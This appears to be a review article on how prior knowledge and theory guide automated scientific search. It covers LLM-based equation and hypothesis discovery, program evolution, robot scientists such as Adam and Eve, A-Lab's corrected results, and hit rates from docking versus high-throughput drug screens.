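Search made no difference when the answer was a disguised textbook equation, but it helped in all four fields when part of the answer was new.

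Scores have risen since 2025. *InsightSR* (2026) reaches 80% on the rearranged equations, up from an earlier best of 50%, when predictions only have to be within 10%. But a formula can predict well and still have the wrong form. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that the methods it tested recovered the right form in less than 10% of cases. A language model judges whether two formulas are equivalent, so these figures also depend on the judge. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 problems in the original study, but the later work had to stop its judge, GPT-5, from altering the constants in the correct equation.

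Rearranging equations doesn't rule out recall either. *A-SR* (2026) points out that the new versions can keep recognisable pieces of the old ones, and that the problem descriptions contain useful hints. The NewtonBench benchmark has a stronger safeguard. It changes the laws of physics, so a program that returns the real law gets the wrong answer. *LLM-AutoSciLab* chooses experiments in a way that resembles the disagreement strategy described earlier. It reports how often several methods found the right form on NewtonBench and on simulated enzyme reactions.

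| Method | Altered physical laws | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| PySR (mutation and selection of formulas) | 24% | 8% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11% | 32% |
| Language model alone | 6% | 0% |
| Language model with code | 7% | 0% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 68% | 35% |

The language model alone did worse than PySR, which uses no knowledge of physics, because the model kept reverting to textbook formulas. In LLM-AutoSciLab, a language model proposes equation forms and PySR fits them. This combination did far better than either part alone, but some of the gain comes from LLM-AutoSciLab's choice of experiments, since PySR alone had to work with fixed data.

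The enzyme results also show the drawback of a narrow hypothesis space. Bayesian experimental design chose among a limited class of candidate mechanisms. It solved 78% of the easy problems, which used standard mechanisms, but none of the hard ones. LLM-AutoSciLab solved 56% of the easy problems and 43% of the hard ones.

### Program search with a language model

AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch both use code evolution. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), AlphaEvolve feeds the best-scoring programs into each new round but doesn't train its language models on the problem. During the search, the models therefore get new information only from the programs and scores in their prompts.

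The most direct way to measure what the model's knowledge adds would be to replace the model with random edits and keep everything else the same. Ablations, which remove one component of a system, have more often kept the model and weakened the selection. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) did this with an AlphaEvolve-style loop. The model did about as well as before when it was given the best earlier programs without their scores, but performance collapsed when it was given randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores.

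The model's knowledge of programming therefore didn't make up for poor examples. This doesn't prove that the model needed good ones, because poor examples might have been worse than none. On the uncertainty inequality, Gideoni and colleagues' random-sampling baseline reached the same bound as code evolution without showing the model any earlier programs. The two experiments suggest that the model's knowledge accounts for much of the performance on some mathematical problems, and that a badly chosen prompt can waste that knowledge.

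The variety of the examples may matter too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that its system could beat AlphaEvolve's result when the model drew on other solutions in the population, but not when it only refined a single line of descent.

More knowledge can help when a model's own proposals stop improving the results. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), 100 rounds of ordinary program evolution raised the score on one scientific problem only from 0.791 to 0.797. A version that also searched the research literature scored clearly higher. But that version also had a debugging agent and could edit several files at once, so the literature search may not account for all of the gain.

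Instructions on how to do science were less useful. The system in *The Little Scientist* (2026) makes a language model state a hypothesis, predict the result and then fill in a worksheet comparing the two. Its developer had the impression that these steps made the results more coherent, but in the ablation they added nothing essential to a minimal loop of proposing and testing code.

### Theories from the literature and from memory

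Hypotheses written in ordinary language are harder to score, because no formula or program settles whether they are right. One solution is to check them against results that other people publish later. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write theories about AI and language processing in response to 100 questions. The model worked either from its memory or from relevant results that their system, Theorizer, found and extracted from up to 100 papers per question. They also asked it for either accurate theories or novel ones. This produced 2,856 theories, drawing on 13,744 papers.

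They then tested the theories on 4,554 papers from the six months after the cutoff. For each law in a theory, a language model wrote about five predictions, searched for papers that tested them, and judged whether the results supported or contradicted them.

| Aim | Source | Supported, where tested | Laws with a relevant later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% |
| Accuracy | Literature | 90% | 51% |
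| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novelty | Literature | 61% | 16% |

The literature made almost no difference to safe theories and a large difference to novel ones. This makes sense if the model's training supplies enough information for a safe theory but too little for a novel one. The model was also overconfident, estimating that 67% of the novel predictions it made without the literature would hold, about twice the share that later papers supported.

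Using the literature cost almost seven times as much. By the break-even formula given earlier, whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a test. If the support rates in the table held for every law, using the literature would be worth the extra cost for novel theories once a test cost more than about 6.5 times as much as writing a law from memory. For safe theories, the threshold would be about 260 times. A laboratory experiment that costs thousands of dollars would probably exceed both thresholds, but a quick calculation might not exceed either.

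Part of the advantage may, however, come from newer information, because the model's knowledge ended in June 2024 and the papers it read ran to June 2025. The 34% figure is based on only 34 laws, because hardly anyone had tested the others. Jansen and colleagues also note that scientists often leave negative results unpublished, which makes contradicting evidence hard to find.

Reading also had a mixed effect on originality. Among the theories that aimed for accuracy, a judge model compared the laws with the same set of papers and found a new effect in 36% of those based on literature and 69% of those from memory. But when the model generating the theories answered the same question repeatedly from memory, it soon produced almost only duplicates. It repeated itself less when it had papers to draw on.

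In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare hypotheses with later papers more loosely. They trained a model on records of its own earlier attempts to develop hypotheses in the life sciences. Later publications were relevant to 6.3% of its hypotheses, compared with 2.5% for GPT-6 and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5. A paper could count as relevant just by supplying a useful measurement or revealing a gap in the evidence, so these percentages measure whether hypotheses are timely more than whether they are true.

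### Hypotheses from data

Other systems look for hypotheses in a dataset and test them on the same data. In ExperiGen, from *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, one language model proposes a hypothesis and a second plans a statistical test, including controls for other explanations. The first model then revises the hypothesis based on the result.

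In speeches from the US Congress, for example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed to identify Republicans, and an earlier method accepted this as one of its best findings. ExperiGen found the same pattern but also checked which party held the majority. Members of the majority party use the phrase more, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The pattern reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority, so ExperiGen rejected the hypothesis.

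Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's and 20% to 25% of those from earlier methods. The ExperiGen paper calls this the false discovery rate, although it measures the reviewers' opinions, not whether the hypotheses are true. The improvement seems to come mainly from better tests. When an ablation removed the statistical test and accepted hypotheses for predicting well, accuracy on new data fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points, but valid hypotheses fell from 18 to 5 on one task and from 16 to 5 on another.

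The same two tasks show how well the model does with prior knowledge but no data. One task concerned news headlines, where examples hardly improve a language model's answers, and the other concerned deceptive reviews, where examples help a great deal. When the generator was given only the variables' names and types, accuracy fell by 7 points on headlines and 20 points on reviews. The generator found only 5 valid hypotheses for headlines and 4 for reviews.

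A system that makes few false discoveries can still miss many true ones. ExperiGen's default testing model confirmed only 50% to 70% of 20 published hypotheses, depending on their difficulty. The strongest model tried, OpenAI's o3, confirmed 70% to 90%.

The best evidence for any single hypothesis came from a live experiment testing ExperiGen's prediction that centred web forms with a soft shadow would attract more sign-ups. A company showed this design to a random half of its visitors and received 15,100 sign-ups from them, against 3,400 from the other half.

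### Searching for surprises

Most theory-guided searches favour hypotheses that prior knowledge makes plausible. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, reward results that contradict what the model believed. Their system asks a language model $n$ times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an analysis, and asks $n$ more times with the result in view. If the model says "true" $k_1$ times before and $k_2$ times after, its average belief goes from

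$$\frac{1+k_1}{2+n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1+k_1+k_2}{2+2n}.$$

The system counts a surprise when this average crosses 0.5. With $n = 10$, if the model outputs "true" 8 times before the analysis and once afterwards, the average falls from 0.75 to 0.45, which is a surprise. If it outputs "true" 3 times afterwards, the average falls only to 0.55, which doesn't count. The search then focuses more on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones.

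With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the system found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies limited to the same number. About 67% of these surprises also surprised people with graduate training in science or engineering. When the system rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, instead of rewarding a measured change of belief, only 11% to 21% surprised people.

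A surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one, just as a positive test is more likely to be false when the condition is rare. Many of AutoDiscovery's surprises were relationships that the model expected but the data did not support, which can also happen when a dataset is too small to show a real relationship. Reviewers found that about 98% of a sample of its analyses were valid and correctly implemented, but this does not show that the findings would hold in new data.

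*Searching for What Matters* (2026) planted 351 cause-and-effect relationships in 15 artificial datasets and checked each proposed hypothesis by intervening in the simulation. Precision is the share of proposals that were correct, recall is the share of planted relationships found, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation mining | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
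| Language model that can't run code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| HypAgent, the authors' system | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

AutoDiscovery did only slightly better than a model that couldn't analyse the data, perhaps because many true relationships are unsurprising. Correlation mining scored almost zero, but the benchmark also requires thresholds, conditions and effect sizes, which correlations alone don't provide.

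The language model's recall of 0.33 is suspiciously high for a method that can't test anything. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the planted relationships, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for them. Related models may rate the same relationships as plausible, so some of the apparent benefit of prior knowledge could come from this resemblance. Prior knowledge was also less useful for details. In about 69% of its misses, HypAgent had found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong.

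A direct way to distinguish discovery from recall is to alter the data so that they contradict the model's prior knowledge. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, did this with wildlife observations. For instance, they moved most of the fungus sightings to spring, although fungi usually appear in autumn. Their system still proposed many hypotheses based on real ecology, but its statistical tests accepted only hypotheses that the altered data supported. The wrong prior knowledge led to wasted tests but not to false discoveries.

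Without a research question, the system found 8 of 9 patterns known from the literature in the unaltered data. Two rival systems that received partial guidance found 3 each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the guidance narrowed the search, but the systems differed in other ways too.

### Ideas before and after execution

Many studies of research ideas stop at asking judges what they think. In blind reviews, experts had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than those of human researchers. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether such ratings predict good research. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model, and had reviewers rate the completed projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in rating:

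| Rating | Language model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After execution, they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers of the finished projects could see experimental results, whereas the earlier reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work.

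Selection may explain part of the drop. The model's ideas came from a system that generated 4,000 starting ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. When an imperfect ranking picks the best of so many candidates, the winners tend to include ideas that only look good. Generating more candidates doesn't fix this, and can make it worse if the ranking consistently misses the same flaws.

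Language models can score thousands of ideas in place of human judges, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) warns that model judges vary greatly between tasks and need checking against people. Results from completed computer experiments also need human checks. Jansen and colleagues cite an earlier system, CodeScientist, which ran its own experiments and reported discoveries, only 30% of which passed an expert's code review and replication.

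## Laboratories that choose their own experiments

The benchmark experiments on equations and generated hypotheses ran mostly on computers, where one more test often takes almost no time or money. In a *closed-loop laboratory*, software and robots run the search loop with physical experiments. A single test can take days and use up expensive chemicals, so the choice of experiment matters more. By the break-even rule given earlier, even weak guidance is worth using if it takes only a short calculation and each test is a two-day yeast culture.

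### A logical model of yeast

The computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built the first "Robot Scientist", which they presented in 2004. It had to work out which yeast genes code for which enzymes, the proteins that drive particular chemical reactions. It studied the reactions yeast uses to make three amino acids. A mutant that lacks one of the genes can't complete the chain of reactions, so it grows only if someone adds a chemical that the chain normally produces after the missing step.

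*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes the logical model behind the system, a network in which enzymes connect one chemical to the next. The model predicts that a mutant will grow only if a path leads from the supplied chemicals to all three amino acids. The program can also work backwards from a failure to grow to a missing reaction that would explain it, a kind of inference called *abduction*. Each hypothesis it produces this way links one gene to one enzyme.

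*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a yeast mutant that lacks the gene YPR060C and doesn't grow on the basic medium. It grows if prephenate is added, but not if chorismate is. Since yeast normally turns chorismate into prephenate, the missing gene probably codes for the enzyme that does this.

The program chooses experiments by their expected cost. Let $H$ be the set of hypotheses that are still possible, $c_t$ the price of experiment $t$, and $g_t$ the probability that the yeast grows in it. The expected cost $V$ of finding the right hypothesis is

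$$V(H) = \min_{t}\big[\,c_t + g_t\,V(H_t^{+}) + (1-g_t)\,V(H_t^{-})\,\big],$$

where the minimum covers the experiments not yet done, $H_t^{+}$ contains the hypotheses that predict growth, and $H_t^{-}$ contains the rest. An exact solution takes too long to compute, so the program estimates the later costs. It multiplies the average price of the remaining experiments by roughly the number of yes-or-no results needed to single out one hypothesis.

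Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely. Experiment A costs £10, experiment B costs £50, and the others cost £100 on average. A only separates one hypothesis from the other seven. If those seven remain, the program allows for three more experiments, so the expected total cost is $10 + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 300$, or about £273. B splits the hypotheses four against four, so two more experiments are enough whatever the result. That brings the total to £250, so the program picks B.

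### The 2004 comparison with random choice

The team compared this strategy with choosing experiments at random and with always choosing the cheapest one left. In the design described in Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight mutants and nine chemicals, which it could add singly or in pairs, giving 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so each strategy got only five rounds, or about ten days.

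*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the planned strategy cost a third as much as choosing the cheapest experiment first and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Craven quotes a further finding that the planned strategy needed no more rounds to reach a given accuracy than the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. This was true even though the robot's growth measurements had about 25% noise.

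The hundredfold saving depends heavily on the price list. Phosphoenolpyruvate costs 9,375 on the university's relative scale, while the other eight chemicals cost between 10 and 633. It appears in one in five of the possible mixtures and accounts for almost 90% of the average price of a random experiment. The cheapest-first rule avoids it without using any biology. The two reported ratios imply that this rule alone cut costs about 33-fold compared with random choice, and that the biological model cut them a further threefold.

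The model also saved time, though the gain was smaller. In an earlier simulation of the same task, the planned strategy took 4 days to reach 80% accuracy, random choice took 6 and cheapest-first took 10. Random choice was therefore faster than cheapest-first, even though it was the most expensive of the three.

Choosing experiments by theory clearly beat random choice here, whereas it usually lost in the simulations by Dubova and colleagues, probably because the theory here was right. King and colleagues had fitted their model to existing knowledge of the pathway and to their own growth experiments. The robot only had to rediscover which gene belonged where, and the true answer was certain to be in its hypothesis space. The 2004 experiment didn't test how the strategy performs when the model is wrong.

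### Adam's twenty hypotheses

Adam, the fully automated successor, first repeated the 2004 task with slightly better results. It then looked for genes that nobody had identified. Purely logical hypothesis generation was too slow for a model of the whole yeast metabolism, which included about 1,200 genes, so the team used a different generator.

According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 study, Adam searched its model for "orphan" enzymes, whose reactions occur in yeast but whose genes are unknown, and kept those that should affect growth. It looked up genes for the same class of enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. The method assumes that genes with a common ancestor often keep the same function.

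Adam's database contained only one gene, from the rat, for an enzyme that biologists had studied since the 1950s. Three yeast genes resembled it, so Adam hypothesized that each of them encoded the enzyme. To test this, it picked available chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme in its model and compared how normal yeast and each mutant responded to them, repeating every combination 24 times. The results supported all three hypotheses. Human researchers later purified the three proteins and found that each could carry out the reaction.

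Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes in all. Growth tests and a later search of the literature by the team gave these results:

| Result | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New, and supported by the growth tests | 12 |
| Already well supported in the literature | 6 |
| Supported by the growth tests but probably wrong | 1 |
| Not supported by the growth tests | 1 |

The six known genes provided an accidental check on the method, because Adam's database was incomplete and the program had proposed them without access to the known answers. The growth tests detected five of the six.

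Adam was probably wrong in proposing that the gene BCY1 codes for the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 chemicals it tested affected the growth of the BCY1 mutant differently from that of normal yeast, and the probability of such a clear difference arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000. But other researchers had good evidence that BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, which may explain the whole effect. Adam's model contained no control mechanisms, so the program couldn't generate this explanation. The difference in growth was real, so repeating the experiments would only have confirmed it.

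Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* that Adam succeeded partly because its builders left so much out of the theory. The program proposed only hypotheses that its equipment could test. The BCY1 case shows the drawback of that simplicity. It also makes the other new findings less certain, because direct protein tests covered only two of the 12.

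### Eve's search for drugs

Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) introduced a third robot, Eve, in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*. Eve begins by testing a random part of a compound library and retesting the hits. It uses the results to train a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. It then chooses further compounds whose predicted activity is high or uncertain, much as in Bayesian optimisation.

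Physically comparing guided screening with brute force would have taken thousands of cycles, so Williams and colleagues had Eve screen all 14,400 compounds in a library once, then simulated both strategies on the recorded results. They counted each compound that guided screening left untested as a saving, and missed hits and extra rounds of selection as costs. In a simulated search for compounds against a malaria enzyme, the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the library. Guided screening was more economical than brute force under most of the costs they tried. It did best when tests were fast and compounds were expensive compared with the value of a missed hit.

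This is good evidence that a search can save money by learning from its own results. It is weaker evidence about prior knowledge, because Eve's model started without any data on which compounds work. The paper mentions that knowledge could be used from the start to order the library, either by molecular diversity or by a simulation of how well each compound fits the target. Williams and colleagues tried neither ordering and compared Eve only with a fixed random order.

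Eve made its best-known find in brute-force mode, testing every compound in a library of about 1,600 approved drugs because the team considered the library too small for guided selection. One compound, TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer treatment, strongly inhibited an enzyme of a malaria parasite. In a follow-up test, the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times more sensitive to the compound than the human version. People had still used a good deal of knowledge to choose a library of existing drugs and an enzyme that malaria drugs already target.

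### Genesis and language models with logical constraints

The newest robot in this line, Genesis, returns to yeast biology. Gower and colleagues describe a system of 1,000 small computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast and a logical model called LGEM+. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King explains that a continuous flow of nutrients lets experimenters control how fast the cells grow, which helps them study the cells' internal workings. King also distinguishes Genesis from most automated laboratories, including Eve, because they look for a better drug or battery material rather than test explanations.

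Other recent work adds language models. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) started with about 60,000 facts about yeast, written as logical statements. A program searched them for patterns shared by many mutants. A statistical model then linked these patterns to measured levels of amino acids, producing 1,933 hypotheses. For example, mutants sensitive to lithium tended to contain little arginine, so adding arginine should help yeast survive lithium.

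The language model designed experiments that the laboratory could perform and translated them into a machine-readable form, but it didn't generate these hypotheses. This division of labour guards against some of the model's weaknesses. When Brunnsåker and colleagues tried more complicated hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect.

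The system tested nine hypotheses, choosing the one with the strongest statistical link for each amino acid. Three effects went in the predicted direction, three went in the opposite direction, and three, including the one for arginine and lithium, were unclear. The predictions were therefore right for half of the six clear effects, no better than chance, although six cases are far too few to establish the real rate.

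One of the three correct predictions came from the loop itself. Glutamate had unexpectedly helped yeast exposed to formic acid. The system analysed the chemicals in those cells, selected aminoadipate, and predicted that it would also help. The laboratory used data from an earlier experiment, rather than a new one, to reject a different hypothesis.

Brunnsåker and colleagues emphasise that most experiments found significant interactions between an amino acid and a source of stress, several of them new. Their control experiments suggest that such interactions are easy to find. In each of the first seven experiments, the robots also tested a second amino acid as a negative control, to check that the effect was specific. The control significantly changed the growth of the stressed yeast in all seven, while the hypothesised amino acid did so in only five. The controls were not a random sample,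 since five were alanine, and in three experiments the effect of the hypothesised amino acid stood out from that of the control. But a high rate of significant results is weak evidence that the experiments were well guided if other amino acids produce such results just as often.

### A-Lab's targets, recipes and corrections

In materials science, the best-known closed-loop laboratory is A-Lab, which mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It ran for 17 days and used prior knowledge for three different decisions:

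- *What to make.* The targets were compounds that calculations by the Materials Project, a public database, and Google DeepMind had predicted to be stable.
- *How to make it.* Language models trained on published syntheses proposed the first recipes.
- *What to try after a failure.* An active-learning program combined the results so far with thermodynamic data to choose different ingredients. It tried to avoid by-products so stable that too little energy would be left to form the target.

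The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* gives the original result as 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of these, and active learning produced the other six. Active learning took over only where the first recipes had done badly, so it faced harder targets, and the difference in counts doesn't show that the literature is the better guide. The success rate is also weak evidence about the calculations that picked the targets, since the laboratory made no comparable attempt at compounds that the calculations had rejected.

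In 2024, the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues argued that A-Lab had not found any new materials. They objected mainly to the way it identified its products. The laboratory recorded how each powder scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with those expected for known and predicted compounds. Similar structures can produce patterns that are hard to tell apart.

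The predictions assumed that every element has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real powder, two metals often share the same positions at random, and the result may be a known material. The critics thought this applied to about two-thirds of the claimed successes. If so, the error began in the theory that selected the targets, and the test was too weak to detect it.

Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty in an *Author Correction* (2026). According to Briefly's summary of the correction, *Author correction*, a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%.

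The change to the novelty claim matters more. Briefly's summary explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, but not necessarily to science. A-Lab may still be a good automatic synthesiser, but the 36 compounds can no longer all be counted as discoveries. Earlier work may also have made the recipes easier to find. If chemists had already made a disordered version of a target, the language models could have learned from a published recipe for nearly the same material.

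### Missing random arms

Adam's 2009 study, the 2026 yeast experiments and A-Lab all lack a comparison group of randomly chosen tests with the same budget. One reason is the number of possible experiments. King and colleagues calculated that testing every yeast gene with every pair of 500 chemicals would take 1.5 billion experiments, or more than 4,000 years at 1,000 a day. Even a small random group takes robot time from experiments that look more promising, and a team trying to show that its laboratory can make discoveries has little reason to give up that time.

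But a random group can be informative without covering every possible pair. Eighteen of Adam's 20 hypotheses passed the growth tests, a hit rate of 90%. If the team had also tested 20 random pairs of genes and enzymes and none had passed, the hit rate for random pairs would probably be below 14%, which would mean that Adam's guidance had raised it at least sixfold. If ten of the random pairs had passed, the growth test would have looked much less convincing, since few random pairs can be correct.

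Without such a group, nobody can calculate the enrichment, because the base rate is unknown. Nor can anyone tell how much of a laboratory's success comes from its theory and how much from robots that can run many careful experiments. The 2004 study could separate these because all its strategies used the same robot. Eve's designers did so with less work by testing a whole library once and replaying the search afterwards, but this works only if the library is small enough to test in full.

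## Hit rates in large screens of molecules, materials and genes

Large screens can show how often unselected hypotheses pass a test, a rate most closed-loop laboratories never measure. Drug companies and geneticists often test every member of a collection, and materials scientists calculate results for millions of candidates. But few of them designed these screens to compare search methods, so the guided and unguided searches often differ in other ways too.

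### Docking and high-throughput screening

Many drugs work by binding to a protein and blocking it. In *high-throughput screening*, robots mix every compound in a collection with the protein and measure whether the protein still works. This is brute-force search, although chemists chose the collection. *Docking* is theory-guided search. A program uses the protein's three-dimensional structure to try each molecule in many positions in the binding site and score how well it fits. Chemists then buy or make some of the best-scoring molecules and test them.

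In *Molecular docking and high-throughput screening for novel inhibitors of protein tyrosine phosphatase-1B*, Doman, McGovern and colleagues (2002) used both methods on PTP1B, an enzyme implicated in type 2 diabetes. They counted a molecule as a hit if a concentration below 100 micromolar halved the enzyme's activity.

| | High-throughput screening | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules in the collection | about 400,000 | about 235,000 |
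| Molecules tested in the laboratory | about 400,000 | 365 |
| Hits | 85 | 127 |
| Hit rate | 0.021% | 34.8% |
| Concentration at which the best hit halved activity | 4.2 micromolar | 1.7 micromolar |

The hit rate was more than 1,600 times higher with docking, but docking can't account for all of that. The two searches used different collections, and if hits had been equally common in both, the docked collection would have contained only about 50. Docking found 127 in 365 tests, so either the docked collection was richer in hits or the laboratory tests used on it detected them more easily. The docked collection had at least 127 hits among 235,000 molecules, a base rate of at least 0.054%, so docking raised the hit rate at most 644-fold, and by less if the untested molecules included more hits. Even a small fraction of that increase would justify the computing time.

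The two lists of hits had little in common. *IspE Inhibitors Identified by a Combination of In Silico and In Vitro*, a similar comparison on another enzyme, also found that the two methods' hits were chemically distinct. One of its docking hits belonged to a class with 185 members among the roughly 6,000 molecules in the laboratory's collection, but the laboratory screen found no hits in that class. Most of the 185 had extra groups of atoms that probably collided with the protein. A brute-force search can therefore test many versions of a good idea and still miss it if the collection lacks the right one.

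*Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) compared the two methods on the same collection of molecules, looking for inhibitors of an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. A high-throughput screen of 70,563 molecules produced 1,274 hits, but 95% of these were *aggregators*, molecules that clump into particles and trap enzymes indiscriminately. The remaining 70 included 25 chemical relatives of penicillin, but no new molecule that bound specifically and reversibly. The researchers then docked the same collection and tested 16 promising molecules at higher concentrations, finding two modest inhibitors.

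Docking thus found two true hits that the full screen had missed. This was partly because the docking hits were tested at higher concentrations, which would be impractical for a whole collection because even more molecules would clump. The full screen also shows why a low base rate makes most positive results false. Repeating the same test would not have exposed the false positives, since an aggregator blocks the enzyme every time. The researchers identified the aggregators by adding detergent, which breaks up the clumps.

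### Larger libraries of molecules

Chemists can also dock molecules that nobody has made yet, as long as a supplier could make them to order. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* estimates that suppliers list close to 100 billion such molecules and could make more than 4 trillion. Searching these libraries combines brute force with theory, because a computer goes through a huge number of molecules and chemists use the docking scores to choose the few hundred they test in the laboratory. A larger library needs more computing but no more laboratory tests.

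*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) examined whether a larger library gives a higher hit rate. It docked 1.7 billion molecules against beta-lactamase, tested 1,521 of them, and compared the results with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, of which 44 were tested. According to the medchemash blog post *Virtual screening. Validated*, the larger screen produced 290 hits among 1,296 well-behaved, high-scoring molecules (22.4%), and the smaller one produced 5 among 44 (11.4%).

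This doubling could be partly due to chance, because the smaller screen tested only 44 molecules. If its true hit rate had also been 22.4%, a sample of that size would have contained five hits or fewer about one time in twenty. The 2025 study found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. A comparison of 44 molecules from each screen gave a larger difference, 47.7% against 11.4%, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the two screens also selected their molecules differently. The chemists picked some molecules from the larger screen by eye and others by score alone.

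The hit rate depends on the cut-off used to define a hit. Of the 290 hits, 122 were so weak that they counted only because the cut-off was 400 micromolar. With a cut-off of 166 micromolar, the hit rate would have been 13%. This change in cut-off affects the hit rate nearly as much as making the library 17 times larger appeared to. Laboratories often use different cut-offs, so their published hit rates can't be compared directly.

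Results for other proteins are similar. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared libraries of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules. The larger library contained about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and its hits bound more strongly. Some of these hits also activated or suppressed the receptor at low concentrations, while none from the smaller library measurably did either. However, chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

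Testing molecules with a wide range of docking scores gives better evidence that the score contains real information. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a search of 138 million molecules for ones that bind to the dopamine D4 receptor. The hit rate fell almost steadily as the score got worse. When experts looked at the docked molecules and chose which to test, their choices were more potent but no more likely to be hits. If usefulness counts towards yield, the experts raised it in a way that the hit rate doesn't measure.

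Many published comparisons are too small to show which method is better. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, an entry to a competition for predicting which molecules bind to a protein, about 3.4% of the molecules chosen by docking were hits. Another method, which looks for molecules with a suitable arrangement of chemical features, produced no hits in 24 tests. A method with the same hit rate as docking would also produce no hits in 24 tests about 45% of the time.

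Selective reporting is also a problem, because teams have more reason to write up a successful screen than a failed one. medchemash complains that cherry-picking is common in computational drug discovery. The group that ran the beta-lactamase comparison has responded by publishing the docking scores and laboratory results from its campaigns against 11 proteins, covering 6.3 billion docked molecules and 3,729 tested ones. Anyone can now check how well the scores predicted the results, including for molecules that failed.

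Docking a whole library becomes impractical as its size approaches a trillion molecules. Chemists usually look at only the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a docking list, so a program that could identify those molecules in advance might speed up the search ten-thousandfold or more. Several groups train predictors for this purpose. But a predictor of docking scores also reproduces the errors in those scores, some of which become more serious as libraries grow.

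### Molecules that cheat the score

Suppose a docking program overrates one molecule in a million so badly that it scores higher than any real binder. A library of a million molecules then contains about one such mistake, and a library of a billion contains about a thousand. A laboratory that tests the 100 top-scoring molecules would test about one overrated molecule from the smaller library, but only overrated molecules from the larger one.

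*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that degenerate hypotheses, here molecules that score well because of approximations in the scoring method, can dominate the hit lists from large libraries. To counter this, the study rescored the best molecules with a different method, on the assumption that a molecule that benefits from one method's weaknesses is unlikely to benefit from another's.

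Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes how the researchers first rescored more than 1,400 molecules that they had already tested against beta-lactamase. The second method, which estimates the effect of the surrounding water differently, gave unusual scores to 268 of them, and 262 of those had shown no activity. The researchers then chose 128 very high-scoring molecules that nobody had tested, and used the second method to flag the suspicious ones before making all 128.

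| Second method's verdict | Molecules tested | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 39 | 0 |
| Not suspicious | 89 | 51 |

Testing only the molecules that passed both methods would have raised the hit rate from 40% to 57% without losing any hits. The experiment is convincing because the researchers also made and tested the molecules they expected to fail. Most screens leave those out, so nobody learns whether the filter discarded any hits.

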